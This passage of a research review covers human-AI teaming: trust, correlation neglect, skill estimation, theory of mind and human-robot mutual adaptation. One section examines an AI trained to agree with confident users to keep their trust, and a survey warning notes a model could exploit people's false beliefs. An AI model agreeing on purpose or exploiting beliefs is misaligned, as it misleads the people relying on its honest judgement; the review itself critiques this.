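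Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, add the effect of trust to this picture. In their confidence-gated model, people keep their own answer when they are sure. When they are unsure, they accept the AI's advice with a probability that depends on how often it contradicted them while they were sure:

chance of accepting advice when unsure = 1 − share of sure cases in which the AI disagreed

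If the person and the advisers make their mistakes independently, A will contradict the person on 14% of the questions the person is sure about, and B on 41%. The person will therefore accept A's advice 86% of the time when unsure, and B's only 59%. The expected totals fall to about 80 with A and 85 with B, so B loses about half its lead because it annoys the person on questions where they didn't need help.

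Amin and colleagues prove that, in general, a single AI can't be best at both agreeing with people and correcting them. They propose using two models, one trained to reproduce people's answers in cases where people are usually sure, and another trained to be right where they are usually unsure. The software can't observe how sure a person is, so for each case it shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. In the invented example, a first model that always agreed with the person would keep their trust at its maximum, and using B's advice on the questions they're unsure about would bring the total back to 91.

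The guaranteed gain from a second model is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of cases in which the person is sure. This product is 0.25 when the person is sure half the time but 0.09 when they are sure 90% of the time. An expert who is nearly always sure would therefore gain little from a second model.

The researchers tested the pair on pictures of five everyday objects, which people usually recognise confidently, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. People working alone were right 65.1% of the time.

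| AI adviser | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to help where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| The pair, chosen by confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The pair of models gave the best team result, but it would have done better without the person. The pair was right 82.6% of the time, far more often than any single model, because the researchers had stopped training each model early, at about human accuracy. Much of the team's gain may therefore have come from better advice rather than preserved trust. A fairer test would compare the pair with an equally accurate single model.

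The team decisions involved no live users either. Amin and colleagues simulated users from a pilot study of people's answers and confidence, and assumed that trust followed their formula. They cite earlier experiments as evidence that disagreement reduces trust, but they can't confirm by how much from their own results.

### Should an AI agree with people to keep their trust?

The argument for the agreeable model is that, under the confidence-gated model, the AI loses nothing by agreeing with a person who is sure. That person would ignore a contradiction anyway, so the AI may as well save its credibility for cases where the person will listen.

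The size of this gain depends on what the pair is compared with. Suppose a third adviser always gives its honest best answer, and is right on 90% of the questions the person is sure about and 85% of the ones they are unsure about. By the same formula, the person would get about 89 of the 100 questions right with this adviser, compared with 91 with the pair. That two-question advantage assumes that people never reconsider an answer they are sure of. If the honest adviser's disagreement led the person to correct two of the three answers they were sure of but got wrong, without changing any right answers to wrong ones, the honest adviser would do as well as the pair.

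The trust the agreeable model preserves is also poorly calibrated, because it depends on how often the AI agrees rather than on how often it is right. Users presumably expect the AI's advice to be its best judgement, and a doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis may have no other warning. Agreeing on purpose is hard to defend when the AI has good evidence that the person is wrong and the mistake could do serious harm.

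For minor matters, the AI could say nothing when the person is sure. In the confidence-gated model, only contradictions reduce trust, so silence would preserve trust as well as agreeing would. Silence would also avoid falsely confirming a wrong answer, which could make the person even surer of it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI's agreement can mislead people even when the AI is honest. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before a test, and a doctor who sees the result raises that estimate to 80%. An AI that sees only the same result also estimates 80%. The AI has added no new evidence, so the right answer is still 80%. But a doctor who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will multiply the odds, turning 4 to 1 (80%) into 16 to 1 (about 94%). Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

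In this case the doctor becomes overconfident but still makes the same diagnosis. Double counting can change the diagnosis when the doctor knows something that the AI doesn't. Suppose the test gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the disease, and the doctor's examination gives odds of 4 to 1 against it. Together they give odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% chance of disease. If the doctor counts the test again because the AI mentions it, the odds become 9 to 4, or a 69% chance, and the test outweighs the examination.

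Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, set out a theory of this effect in February. In November, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extended it and compared it with data. They define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. For someone who ignores overlap completely, a weak AI can do harm when:

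overlap > 1 − (weight the person gives the AI) / 2

If the person gives the AI full weight, this happens when more than half of the evidence overlaps. If they give it half weight, the overlap must exceed 75%, so trusting the AI too little partly protects against double counting.

Suppose a person is right 76% of the time alone and gives the AI's advice full weight, and the overlap is 90%. By Kong and colleagues' formula, advice from an AI that is right 65% of the time would lower the person's accuracy to about 75.1%. An AI with no information would leave it at 76%, so here the more capable AI leads to a slightly worse result. The team is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone only when the AI's own accuracy is between about 74% and 77%. Above that range, the AI does better alone. With 50% overlap, the team stays ahead until the AI's accuracy reaches about 82%.

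The data came from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. They first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw an AI's response and gave a final answer. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% without AI to 82.4% with it. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, less often than GPT-4o alone (88.4%). Workers with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b were right 79.5% of the time, too close to the model's own 78.7% to tell the two apart.

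Workers gave the AI's evidence too little weight, only about 28% of the ideal. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's announcement of the research, leads with a different problem, the danger of not noticing when an AI repeats what one already knows. The results ruled out workers ignoring this overlap completely. Because they gave the AI so little weight, double counting could have made them perform worse than they would alone only if the overlap had been above about 86%. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was highest in maths, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning.

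So these workers mostly lost accuracy by trusting the AI too little, but correcting this in simulation helped only with the stronger AI, GPT-4o. When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they adopted its answer about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that weighed their confidence against the AI's record adopted it 92% of the time and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the same kind of rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because workers could read the AI's response and judge its reasoning, which the rule couldn't.

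The 28% comes from 2024 models and general-knowledge questions, so it may not apply to current systems or to professionals. Double counting could matter more when a radiologist and an AI look at the same scan, because they probably share much more evidence. Zewe suggests that when an AI agrees with a radiologist who may be wrong, the interface could show the AI's uncertainty and prompt the radiologist to look for other information.

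### Where estimates of skill go wrong

The division of work between the AI, Ana and Ben assumed that the AI knew everyone's exact error rate. Suppose its estimate of 6% for Ana's chest X-rays comes from three errors in 50 X-rays. Her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, a range that includes the AI's own 10%. To measure a success rate of around 80% to within five percentage points, the AI would need about 250 cases of each type. Dividing tasks into finer types makes each estimate more relevant but bases it on fewer cases.

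Skills also change, and the basic version of knowledge tracing models learning but not forgetting, so it would miss a skill that faded through lack of practice. A tally can give old cases less weight, but the estimate then rests on fewer cases and becomes noisier. Ignoring learning can also make human-AI teams look worse than they are. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) describes a reanalysis of research in which these teams, on average, did less well than the better of the person or the AI working alone. It concludes that the earlier finding was too pessimistic because people learn.

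The division of work can stop people from learning. If the AI never passes Ana a wrist X-ray, she gets no practice and the AI gets no evidence that she has improved. It could send her one wrist X-ray in 20 to check whether she has. Her current error rate is 18% and the AI's is 12%, so this would add 0.3 errors per 100 wrist X-rays, and someone could check the ones she reads to prevent harm.

Starting estimates based on data from other people create a different problem when they depend on group membership. Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts deferred to an AI's skin cancer diagnosis even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. Professional training therefore seems a reasonable basis for a starting estimate. But a model could just as easily use age, accent or nationality, and even a relevant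 group average can be wrong about an individual.

Suppose two people each get nine of their first 10 cases right. The software starts one at 80% and the other at 50% because of the groups they belong to, and gives each starting figure the weight of 20 cases:

- first person: (16 + 9) / 30 = 0.83
- second person: (10 + 9) / 30 = 0.63

If the AI passes cases only to people whose estimated skill is above 0.75, the second person gets no more work, despite having the same record as the first, and can never correct the estimate. The effect of a starting figure normally fades as evidence comes in, but here the starting figure prevents the AI from collecting more evidence.

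Mistakes like this can affect someone's pay and career as well as the team's accuracy. Centeio Jorge notes that people have good reason to fear being classed as untrustworthy, because they could lose a job or a loan as a result. The EU's AI Act lists software that assigns work based on individual behaviour or personal traits as high-risk. If people could see the system's estimate of them and the cases it was based on, they could at least challenge it.

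## Giving the AI a model of what its human partner knows and intends

A skilled and willing person can still do the wrong thing because they don't know that a corridor is blocked, or that a colleague has already done the job. To foresee such mistakes, an AI needs to estimate what the person believes and is about to do. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to infer someone's beliefs, goals and intentions and to act on the inference.

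*AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds of information a robot can use about its human partner. A model of what the person can do and wants to do helps the robot predict their next move, and a model of how they understand the task helps it predict how its own plan will look to them. Designers have tried writing this information down as explicit facts, giving the robot's planner a second model that represents the person's view, and having a learned model or a language model infer it from what the person does.

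### A shared store of facts

Gervits, Thurston and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, built a pair of robots around a common knowledge base. They used a framework, published in 2017, that came partly from the same laboratory. It stores short logical statements about:

- what each team member, human or robot, can do, can perceive and tends to do
- what each one currently knows, believes and is trying to achieve, and how busy or tired they are
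- who can give orders to whom, and what each member must or may do
- which actions and equipment a job requires
- what each role in the team involves

Rules then add new facts. Suppose a commander sends one robot to a treatment area and tells a second robot to follow it. Under one rule, an available robot accepts a superior's order, so the first robot now has the goal of reaching the treatment area. Under other rules, a robot that has the goal of reaching a place is going there, and a follower is going wherever its leader is going. If someone asks the second robot where it is going, it can name the treatment area even though nobody told it the destination.

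Other rules in the framework track people's beliefs. For example, one rule is that team members believe whatever they hear a colleague say. This makes it easy to keep a record of what a person has learned, but the record will be wrong if the person forgot or doubted what they heard.

Such records matter most when the robots can't contact the person. Suppose a medic and a second location each need a medical kit, and two robots carry one each. Robot 1 is closer to the medic, and Robot 2 is closer to the other location. The robots know that the medic thinks Robot 2 has a kit, and they have no reason to think she knows about Robot 1's, so she will probably walk towards Robot 2. It is therefore better for Robot 2 to meet her, even though Robot 1 is closer, and for Robot 1 to supply the other location.

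When robots share a store of facts, an entry added by one is immediately available to all of them. A human can't read the store directly, so the robots also have to record which people have heard each fact. The weakness of this approach is that a designer must decide in advance which kinds of human belief to record and what counts as evidence for them, and one wrong entry misleads all the robots at once.

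### Testing the shared store

In Gervits and colleagues' experiment, each participant played an astronaut on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, in a virtual-reality room. Their main job was to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map, using coordinates that a rover on the surface read out once a minute. Meanwhile, some of the spacecraft's 72 fuel tubes kept getting damaged. The astronaut had to switch off a damaged tube before one of two robots could repair it. The robots looked for damage without being told to, but also obeyed spoken orders.

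The two robots shared one knowledge base for half of the participants and had separate ones for the rest. All the robots followed the same rules, including one to move on to a wing of the ship that didn't already contain a robot. Robots with separate knowledge bases often had outdated information about each other, so they ended up in the same wing or went to one that the other had just dealt with. Each move between wings took about 30 seconds. Participants could have prevented these overlaps by telling each robot what the other was doing, but they generally didn't.

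| | Shared store | Separate stores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the map task | 81% | 63% |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 54% | 35% |
| Length of the mission (longer is better) | 689 seconds | 516 seconds |
| Average time to repair a tube | 138 seconds | 160 seconds |

The difference in repair time could have been due to chance, but the other three differences were statistically significant. People's ratings of their workload and situational awareness were about the same in both groups. The robots understood about half of the instructions in each group, so one group being better at talking to them doesn't explain the gap.

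These results come from 26 people. The researchers recruited 36 but excluded two for technical problems and eight for very short missions or a score of zero on the map task. The experiment was meant to measure mission length and map-task scores, so the size of the gap may depend on which groups the eight came from.

The bigger limitation is that only the robots shared knowledge with each other. The software did not represent what the astronaut knew or wanted, which Gervits and colleagues leave for future work. So the experiment shows that a person does better with two robots that keep track of each other, but it doesn't test whether robots should keep track of the person's beliefs. Gervits and colleagues argue that the result shows more than that communication helps, because the robots sent each other no messages. But a robot that reads the other robot's location in a shared store has the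 same information as one that receives it in a message. A third group, with robots that messaged each other, would have shown whether the store itself adds anything.

### Planning with two models

Suppose that a robot is searching a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on an old floor plan. The robot has to reach a victim, and its map differs from the commander's in three ways:

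| Route | Commander's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|
| North corridor | 4 minutes | blocked by rubble |
| East stairs | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Basement | no way in | way in through a fallen wall, but flooded |

The robot takes the east stairs. To the commander, this looks like a mistake that wastes three minutes. The robot could explain that the stairs are the quickest route it found, but this wouldn't help, because the commander's map shows a quicker one.

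*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that plans with its own model of the task and keeps an estimate of the human's model, which may differ. An explanation is a set of changes to the human's model, and it is complete if the robot's plan is the best one available under the changed model. The robot looks for the smallest complete set.

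In the example, the software can test each of the three differences in turn. If the robot mentions only the fallen wall or only the flood, the commander will still expect it to take the north corridor. If it mentions only the rubble, the east stairs become the best route on the commander's map, so the robot only needs to say "the north corridor is blocked." The number of possible explanations doubles with each extra difference, so three differences give eight, including saying nothing, and 20 give over a million. The software has to solve a planning problem for each one it tests. Chakraborti and colleagues shorten the search by first trying changes that affect actions in either the robot's plan or the one the human expects.

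The differences can also be about how the robot works. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves. A user who doesn't know this will think tucking the arm is pointless. The smallest explanation is that Fetch can't move until its arm is tucked in. This explanation doesn't mention the lowering, because tucking the arm also lowers the body, so the plan has no separate step for it.

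A minimal explanation can stop working when the human learns more. Suppose the basement route would take five minutes if it were dry, and the robot later tells the commander about the fallen wall for some other reason. The commander, who hasn't heard about the flood, will now think the robot should have gone through the basement. To prevent this, the robot needed to mention both the rubble and the flood at the start. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation "monotonic" if nothing else the human learns from the robot's model can undo it.

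### Explaining or conforming

The robot can also avoid having to explain itself by doing what the human expects. If the rubble only partly blocked the north corridor, the robot might be able to squeeze through in 14 minutes. The commander would see it take the expected route, but the victim would wait twice as long.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) measured this trade-off in a follow-up paper with the same main title, using rescue maps in which rubble blocked some paths. Plans that were best for the robot had an average cost of 5.5 and took 2.5 facts to explain. Plans that fully matched the human's expectations needed no explanation but had a cost of 16. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and took one fact to explain.

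They also tested whether people explain plans this way. Twenty-two students each explained 12 routes to a teammate with an out-of-date map. Students who were free to say as much as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps, while those asked to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest complete explanation. Many also added written comments, and they were less sure that map corrections were enough than that the corrections were needed.

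In a second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw a robot's route and had to decide whether it was the best one or merely a workable one. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. People who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the session, but the experiment had no comparison group without explanations.

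Better understanding may not bring more trust. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared people's reactions to plans from a language model and a conventional planner. The language model's explanations helped people judge plans more accurately but had little effect on their trust, which depended mainly on whether the plans were correct.

### When the robot is wrong about the human

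Model reconciliation depends on the robot's copy of the human's model. In both of the 2018 experiments, the researchers supplied the out-of-date map, so they knew exactly where the two models differed. Outside the laboratory, the robot would have to guess where they differ. If the commander has already heard about the rubble by radio, mentioning it wastes a few seconds. If the commander has heard about the fallen wall but not the flood, an explanation that mentions only the rubble will fail.

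*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to find an explanation that works for every model the human might plausibly have. If the robot can't tell whether the commander knows about the fallen wall, it should mention both the rubble and the flood. Its explanations therefore get longer the less it knows about the person.

The method also assumes that people can find the best plan in their own model as well as the software can. The 2018 results count against this. People asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's route was already the best one on their own map. They were unsure whether they had missed a shorter route, and a list of differences between the maps couldn't reassure them because no relevant difference existed. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) also reports that there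 can be several explanations of the same minimal size, and that people value some of them more than others.

The robot's own model may be wrong too. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only changes that bring the human's model closer to the robot's. This stops the robot from making up a convenient explanation, but if its sensor has mistaken a shadow for rubble, a successful explanation will give the commander the same false belief. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes a dialogue that can correct either model. The dialogue starts when the person interrupts the robot or does something the robot's model didn't predict. A language model then turns the dialogue into changes to the robot's model or the human's.

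Language models might also reduce the need for a complete copy of the human's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) points out that it is unrealistic to expect the user of an assistive robot to describe everything they believe. In its design, a language model reads the user's question and the robot's records, then predicts where the user's beliefs differ from those records. For instance, if the user asks why the robot hasn't brought a cup, they can probably see one that isn't in the robot's records.

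### Inferring intentions from behaviour

People's actions usually show what they intend, so software can learn to infer their intentions from what they do. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI coach that watches a team of two at work and interrupts when their plans seem to conflict. The coach builds on the kind of inference that Seo's group had earlier tried in simulated healthcare.

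They tested it on two computer tasks. In Movers, two teammates carry three heavy boxes to a truck, and it takes both of them to lift each box. In Flood, a police car and a fire engine rescue seven victims from three sites. One vehicle can rescue some victims alone, but four are beyond a broken bridge that both vehicles have to repair together. Teammates can see only part of the map and can't talk to each other, so one may wait at the first box while the other waits at the second.

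Socratic learned from 40 people who played four rounds of each task with a robot teammate. They marked where they were heading as they played, then watched a replay and corrected any mistakes in these labels. Socratic used their moves and 30% of the labels to learn how likely people are to make each move when heading for a particular destination, and how they change their minds about where to go.

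During a new game, the AI applies Bayes' rule after each move to update its estimate of the player's goal, much as OPTIMo does for trust. Suppose a player is equally likely to be heading for box 1 or box 2, then takes a step that is 3.5 times as likely if they are heading for box 1 as if they are heading for box 2. The probability of box 1 rises to 78%, and a second such step raises it to 92%, if the player hasn't changed goals.

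Socratic then estimates how well the team would do with its present intentions and how well it would do with the best shared plan. It interrupts only if:

expected score with the best shared plan − expected score with current intentions > cost of interrupting + safety margin

In Movers, each time step is worth one point. Seo and colleagues set the cost at 1 and the margin at 5, so Socratic intervenes only when the expected saving is more than six steps. It pauses the game, suggests a destination and lets the player decide whether to go there. In Flood, where delay matters little compared with a missed rescue, the cost is zero and the margin is 0.1 victims.

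In the test, 60 people each played with a robot teammate, and Socratic coached half of them. In Movers, teams with Socratic scored 90.8 on average, after subtracting the penalty for interruptions, and teams without it scored 78.6. In Flood, teams with Socratic rescued an average of 6.1 victims, and teams without it rescued 5.3. Socratic interrupted about four times per game in Movers and twice in Flood. Participants rated it 3.8 out of 5 on average in Movers and 3.3 in Flood, and one complained that a suggestion had come too late.

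This is good evidence that the coach helped, but it is less clear that it helped by inferring intentions. Socratic could see the whole map, which the players couldn't, so its suggestions also gave them information they lacked. A coach that regularly recommended the best destination, without estimating where anyone was heading, might have achieved part of the same gain with more interruptions. Two people might also be harder to coordinate than a person and this robot, which followed a policy that a planning algorithm had computed in advance, with hand-written rules for how its intentions changed.

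Socratic models a player's intentions but not their beliefs. If a player in Flood heads for a site where their teammate has already rescued everyone, the software can detect that the trip is wasteful but doesn't represent the false belief behind it. It also needs labelled practice games for each task and a short list of possible destinations, and an office worker's intentions are much harder to list.

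### Asking a language model about its partner

A designer can give a language model a record of what someone has done and ask what that person seems to be trying to do, without needing the list or the practice games. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, using a version of the cooking game Overcooked. A person and an AI agent shared a narrow ring-shaped kitchen and made burgers to order. They earned 15 to 25 points for each burger and lost 10 for each missed order or wrong dish.

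The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. About six times in each game, its theory-of-mind part read the game's history and described the human player in under 100 words. The description covered which orders the player dealt with first, which ingredients they liked to prepare, and how the agent should adapt. One described a player who seemed to favour the most urgent orders, began with the bread and might not follow suggestions. Other parts of the agent used this text to choose tasks and write messages. The description came from the game in progress, unlike the lasting user profiles that some coding agents store. The model was too slow to control each movement, so fixed rules handled routine cooking.

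Zhang and colleagues first paired each version of the agent with another program for 10 games. The version with theory of mind averaged 136 points, and the version without it averaged 115.5. The researchers call this a significant improvement, but scores varied so much from game to game that the gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

In the main experiment, 68 people provided usable data. Each played three games with each version of the agent, without knowing how the two differed. Separate groups could exchange messages both ways, in one direction only, or not at all. The human sent messages by clicking buttons such as "We need bread", and the agent wrote sentences of up to ten words. The table gives the average of each person's best score:

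| Who could send messages | Agent without theory of mind | Agent with theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Human only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Giving the agent a theory of mind made no significant difference to the scores, but it made people feel that the agent understood them better, by about a third of a standard deviation. It also made them feel that they understood the agent slightly better. People based these judgements mostly on what the agent did. They felt understood when it took on a job that complemented theirs instead of repeating it.

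Zhang and colleagues measured the scores, the division of work and people's impressions, but not whether the agent's descriptions of the players were accurate, so people may have felt understood without being understood. Theory of mind was also of little use in this game. Both players could see the whole kitchen, including what the other was carrying, so neither had false beliefs about it for the other to correct. The descriptions could only help the agent predict a person's habits, and the fixed rules and the person's own adjustments may already have been enough to avoid most clashes.

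Teams did worst when messages could go both ways. Time spent typing doesn't explain this, since most people sent less than one message per game on average. People said that sending messages added to their workload and that it was hard to pay attention to the agent's messages while cooking. In a fast game where players can see what each other is doing, a message often repeats what is already visible. Messages would probably be more useful in a task like Movers, where teammates can't see each other much of the time.

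The person also has to model the AI, which is why Zhang and colleagues call the process "mutual". *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) argues that people need theory of mind to use a language model well, because they must estimate the model's knowledge to decide whether to accept an answer or question it further. Using a notebook, by contrast, mainly requires people to know the limits of their own memory.

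### What later studies found

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested more capable language models, but paired them with each other rather than with people. Many used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Players have to work out why a partner chose a particular hint, so theory of mind matters much more than in Overcooked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark on which language models did best in Overcooked. In Hanabi, the best agent, which used GPT-4 Turbo, reached only about half of the maximum score, even when it reasoned explicitly about its partners. However, the language models played as well with unfamiliar partners as with familiar ones, while agents trained by reinforcement learning did much worse with unfamiliar partners. That is a serious drawback for an AI that will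 work with many different people.

*LLM-Hanabi* (2025) found that newer models that reason at length before they answer generally did better at Hanabi. A model's score correlated strongly with how well it inferred what its partner knew (0.76), and less strongly with how well it inferred what its partner thought the model itself knew (0.58). These correlations don't show that theory of mind caused the higher scores, because a more capable model is likely to be better at both the inferences and the game.

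*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause. It compared groups of language models that played cooperation games under different instructions, controlling for each model's maths ability. Telling the models to think about the other players moved them closer to the best outcome for the group, while telling them to reason step by step made no clear difference. The gain was small, at 0.035 on a scale where 0 is the best outcome for the group and 1 is the outcome purely self-interested players would settle for.

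More reasoning about a partner isn't always better. Suppose two cooks meet in a narrow aisle. If one keeps walking and the other predicts this and steps aside, they pass easily. If each predicts that the other will keep walking, both step aside and wait. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) examines whether language-model agents coordinate better when the depth of their reasoning about each other matches. An AI that works with people would have to estimate each person's depth of reasoning, and it may need to treat a newcomer who assumes it will keep going differently from someone who expects it to give way.

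Written tests of theory of mind can also be misleading. Hieu Minh Nguyen's survey in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* found that language models matched adults on some standard tests but failed when researchers made simple changes to the questions. The models it covers are now old, but the tests can still mislead because a model may have seen similar questions in training.

Nguyen also warns that the ability to infer what people believe can be used against them. Language models can already estimate a writer's age, gender and education from ordinary text, and a model that also recognised someone's false beliefs could exploit those beliefs instead of correcting them. The survey recommends testing models in realistic settings, such as personal assistants, rather than only with question-and-answer tests, so that researchers can observe what a model does with its inferences.

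## How people and AI partners adjust to each other over repeated work

The methods described so far estimate a person's trust, skill and beliefs as if only the AI were learning, but the person is also learning about the AI and changing how they work with it. An estimate can therefore become wrong because the AI acted on it. Suppose a writing assistant learns that an editor checks every figure in its drafts, so it stops marking the ones it is unsure about. The editor sees fewer warnings, concludes that the figures have become more reliable, and starts checking only a few, while the assistant's user model still describes someone who checks them all.

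Developers usually align language models with what people want by asking them which of several answers they prefer. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, argue that this method misses how people change as they work with an AI, because it judges each answer on its own. Their example is a programmer who relies on a coding assistant to work quickly, becomes more careful after some wrong suggestions, and relaxes again once the assistant proves reliable. An answer that the programmer likes now may lead to over-reliance later, so Chen and colleagues propose rewarding an AI for how a whole series of exchanges turns out. Their paper sets out a research agenda rather than a tested method. Roboticists have tried more specific solutions for over a decade.

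### Swapping roles

Human crew members sometimes swap jobs in training to learn what their colleagues need from them. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, adapted this to a task where a person places screws and a robot drills them. Some people like to place all the screws before the robot drills any, and others want it to drill each screw straight away.

Training alternates between two kinds of round in a simulator. In the first, the person and the robot keep their normal roles, and the robot counts how often the person responds to each of its actions in a particular way, which improves its predictions of the person. In the second, they switch roles. The person does the drilling, and the robot adds a fixed bonus to the value of each drilling action the person chooses in a given situation. The software then computes a new plan from the updated predictions and values.

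Thirty-six people trained a robot either by cross-training or by rating each of its actions as good, neutral or bad. The robot always started with a plan that clearly differed from what the person wanted. After training, participants marked what they wanted the robot to do at each step. Their choices matched the robot's plan 96% of the time in the cross-training group and 75% of the time in the rating group. They then did the task with a real industrial robot. When asked whether they trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time, the cross-training group averaged 3.8 out of 5 and the rating group averaged 2.8.

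Nikolaidis and Shah also timed the 20 people who preferred to place the next screw while the robot was drilling. Those who had cross-trained spent 5.4 seconds moving at the same time as the robot, compared with 3.2 seconds for the others, an increase of 71%. They spent 7.2 seconds waiting for the robot, compared with 10.2. The paper calls this a 41% reduction, but it is 29%. (The rating group waited 41% longer than the cross-training group.)

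Swapping roles also lets the person show the robot the right action, whereas a bad rating only marks an action as wrong. The study had no third group that demonstrated the drilling without swapping roles, so it couldn't measure how much the swapping itself contributed. Cross-training took slightly longer, though the researchers couldn't measure the training time reliably.

### Leading the willing and following the rest

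Cross-training fits the robot to the person's preferences, which is a drawback when the person prefers a poor strategy. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The pair does better if the robot faces the door, because its sensor can then detect the exit. A newcomer who doesn't know this may try to turn the table the other way, and if both keep turning it in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

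The robot's user model contains one hidden variable, the person's adaptability, *α*. This is the probability that the person will switch to the robot's strategy after a disagreement. Someone with an *α* of 0 never switches, and someone with an *α* of 1 switches immediately. To keep the calculation manageable, the model assumes that people react only to the last few moves. When a person refuses to switch, the robot applies Bayes' rule to each possible value of *α*:

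new P(*α*) = P(*α*) × (1 − *α*) / (the sum of P(*α*) × (1 − *α*) over all values)

If the person does switch, *α* takes the place of 1 − *α*. Suppose the robot considers five values and starts with all of them equally likely:

| | *α* = 0 | *α* = 0.25 | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 0.75 | *α* = 1 | Chance of switching next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
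| After one refusal | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| After two refusals | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 17% |

A planner of the POMDP type then decides whether to hold out or give in. In one version of the task, the better strategy earns 20 points and the other earns 15, and each time step reduces the value of later points by 10%. Suppose that each disagreement takes one step. If the robot gives in immediately, the pair gets 15 points. If it holds out once and then gives in, and *p* is the chance that the person switches, the pair can expect:

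0.9 × (20*p* + 15(1 − *p*))

This is more than 15 only when *p* is above one-third. So the robot holds out at the first disagreement, when *p* is 50%, and leads people who are willing to change. If the person refuses once, *p* falls to 25% and the robot gives in.

The model allows a person's strategy to change but treats their adaptability, *α*, as fixed. Nikolaidis and colleagues expected that, over repeated tasks, stubborn people would come to trust a robot that gave in to them and would then become more willing to adapt. An experiment with 43 people did not support this. In another experiment, with 58 people, those who had refused to adapt when carrying the table were also less likely to adapt when they met a robot in a corridor. Adaptability may therefore be partly a lasting trait, which would make it easier to estimate than if it changed with every event.

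### How many people followed the robot

In the main table-carrying experiment, 69 people did the task online by watching videos. They were more likely to adopt the better strategy with the mutually adaptive robot than with a cross-trained one. They also trusted the mutually adaptive robot more than one that always insisted on the better strategy. But the evidence for the difference in trust is weak. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model*, report a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05.

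Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues tested mutual adaptation with a real robot arm in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*. Fifty-one people each used a joystick three times to direct the arm towards one of two bottles. After they said which bottle they wanted, the researchers made the other one the better choice. Nine of the 16 people who worked with the mutually adaptive robot directed the arm to the better bottle on their last attempt. Of the 17 people whose robot always followed them, only two changed their goal at any point.

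Trust in the mutually adaptive robot averaged 3.9 out of 5, significantly higher than trust in a robot that ignored the person and always went for the better bottle. The robot that always followed the person had the highest average, but its lead over the mutually adaptive robot could have been due to chance.

The joystick in this experiment sent requests to the robot instead of moving the arm directly, so a planner that only maximised points would have ignored the person. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted 0.32 points for each step on which the person and the robot seemed to have different goals. The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, so the robot could disagree for about three steps while trying to change the person's mind before the penalties outweighed the extra point. The penalty represents lost trust, but the researchers chose its size without measuring how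 much a disagreement reduces trust.

Speaking worked better than holding out silently. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 151 people do the table task online:

| What the robot could do | People who adopted its strategy |
|---|---|
| Turn the table only | 60% |
| Also say that it thought it knew the best way | 79% |
| Also ask the person to turn the table a particular way | 100% |

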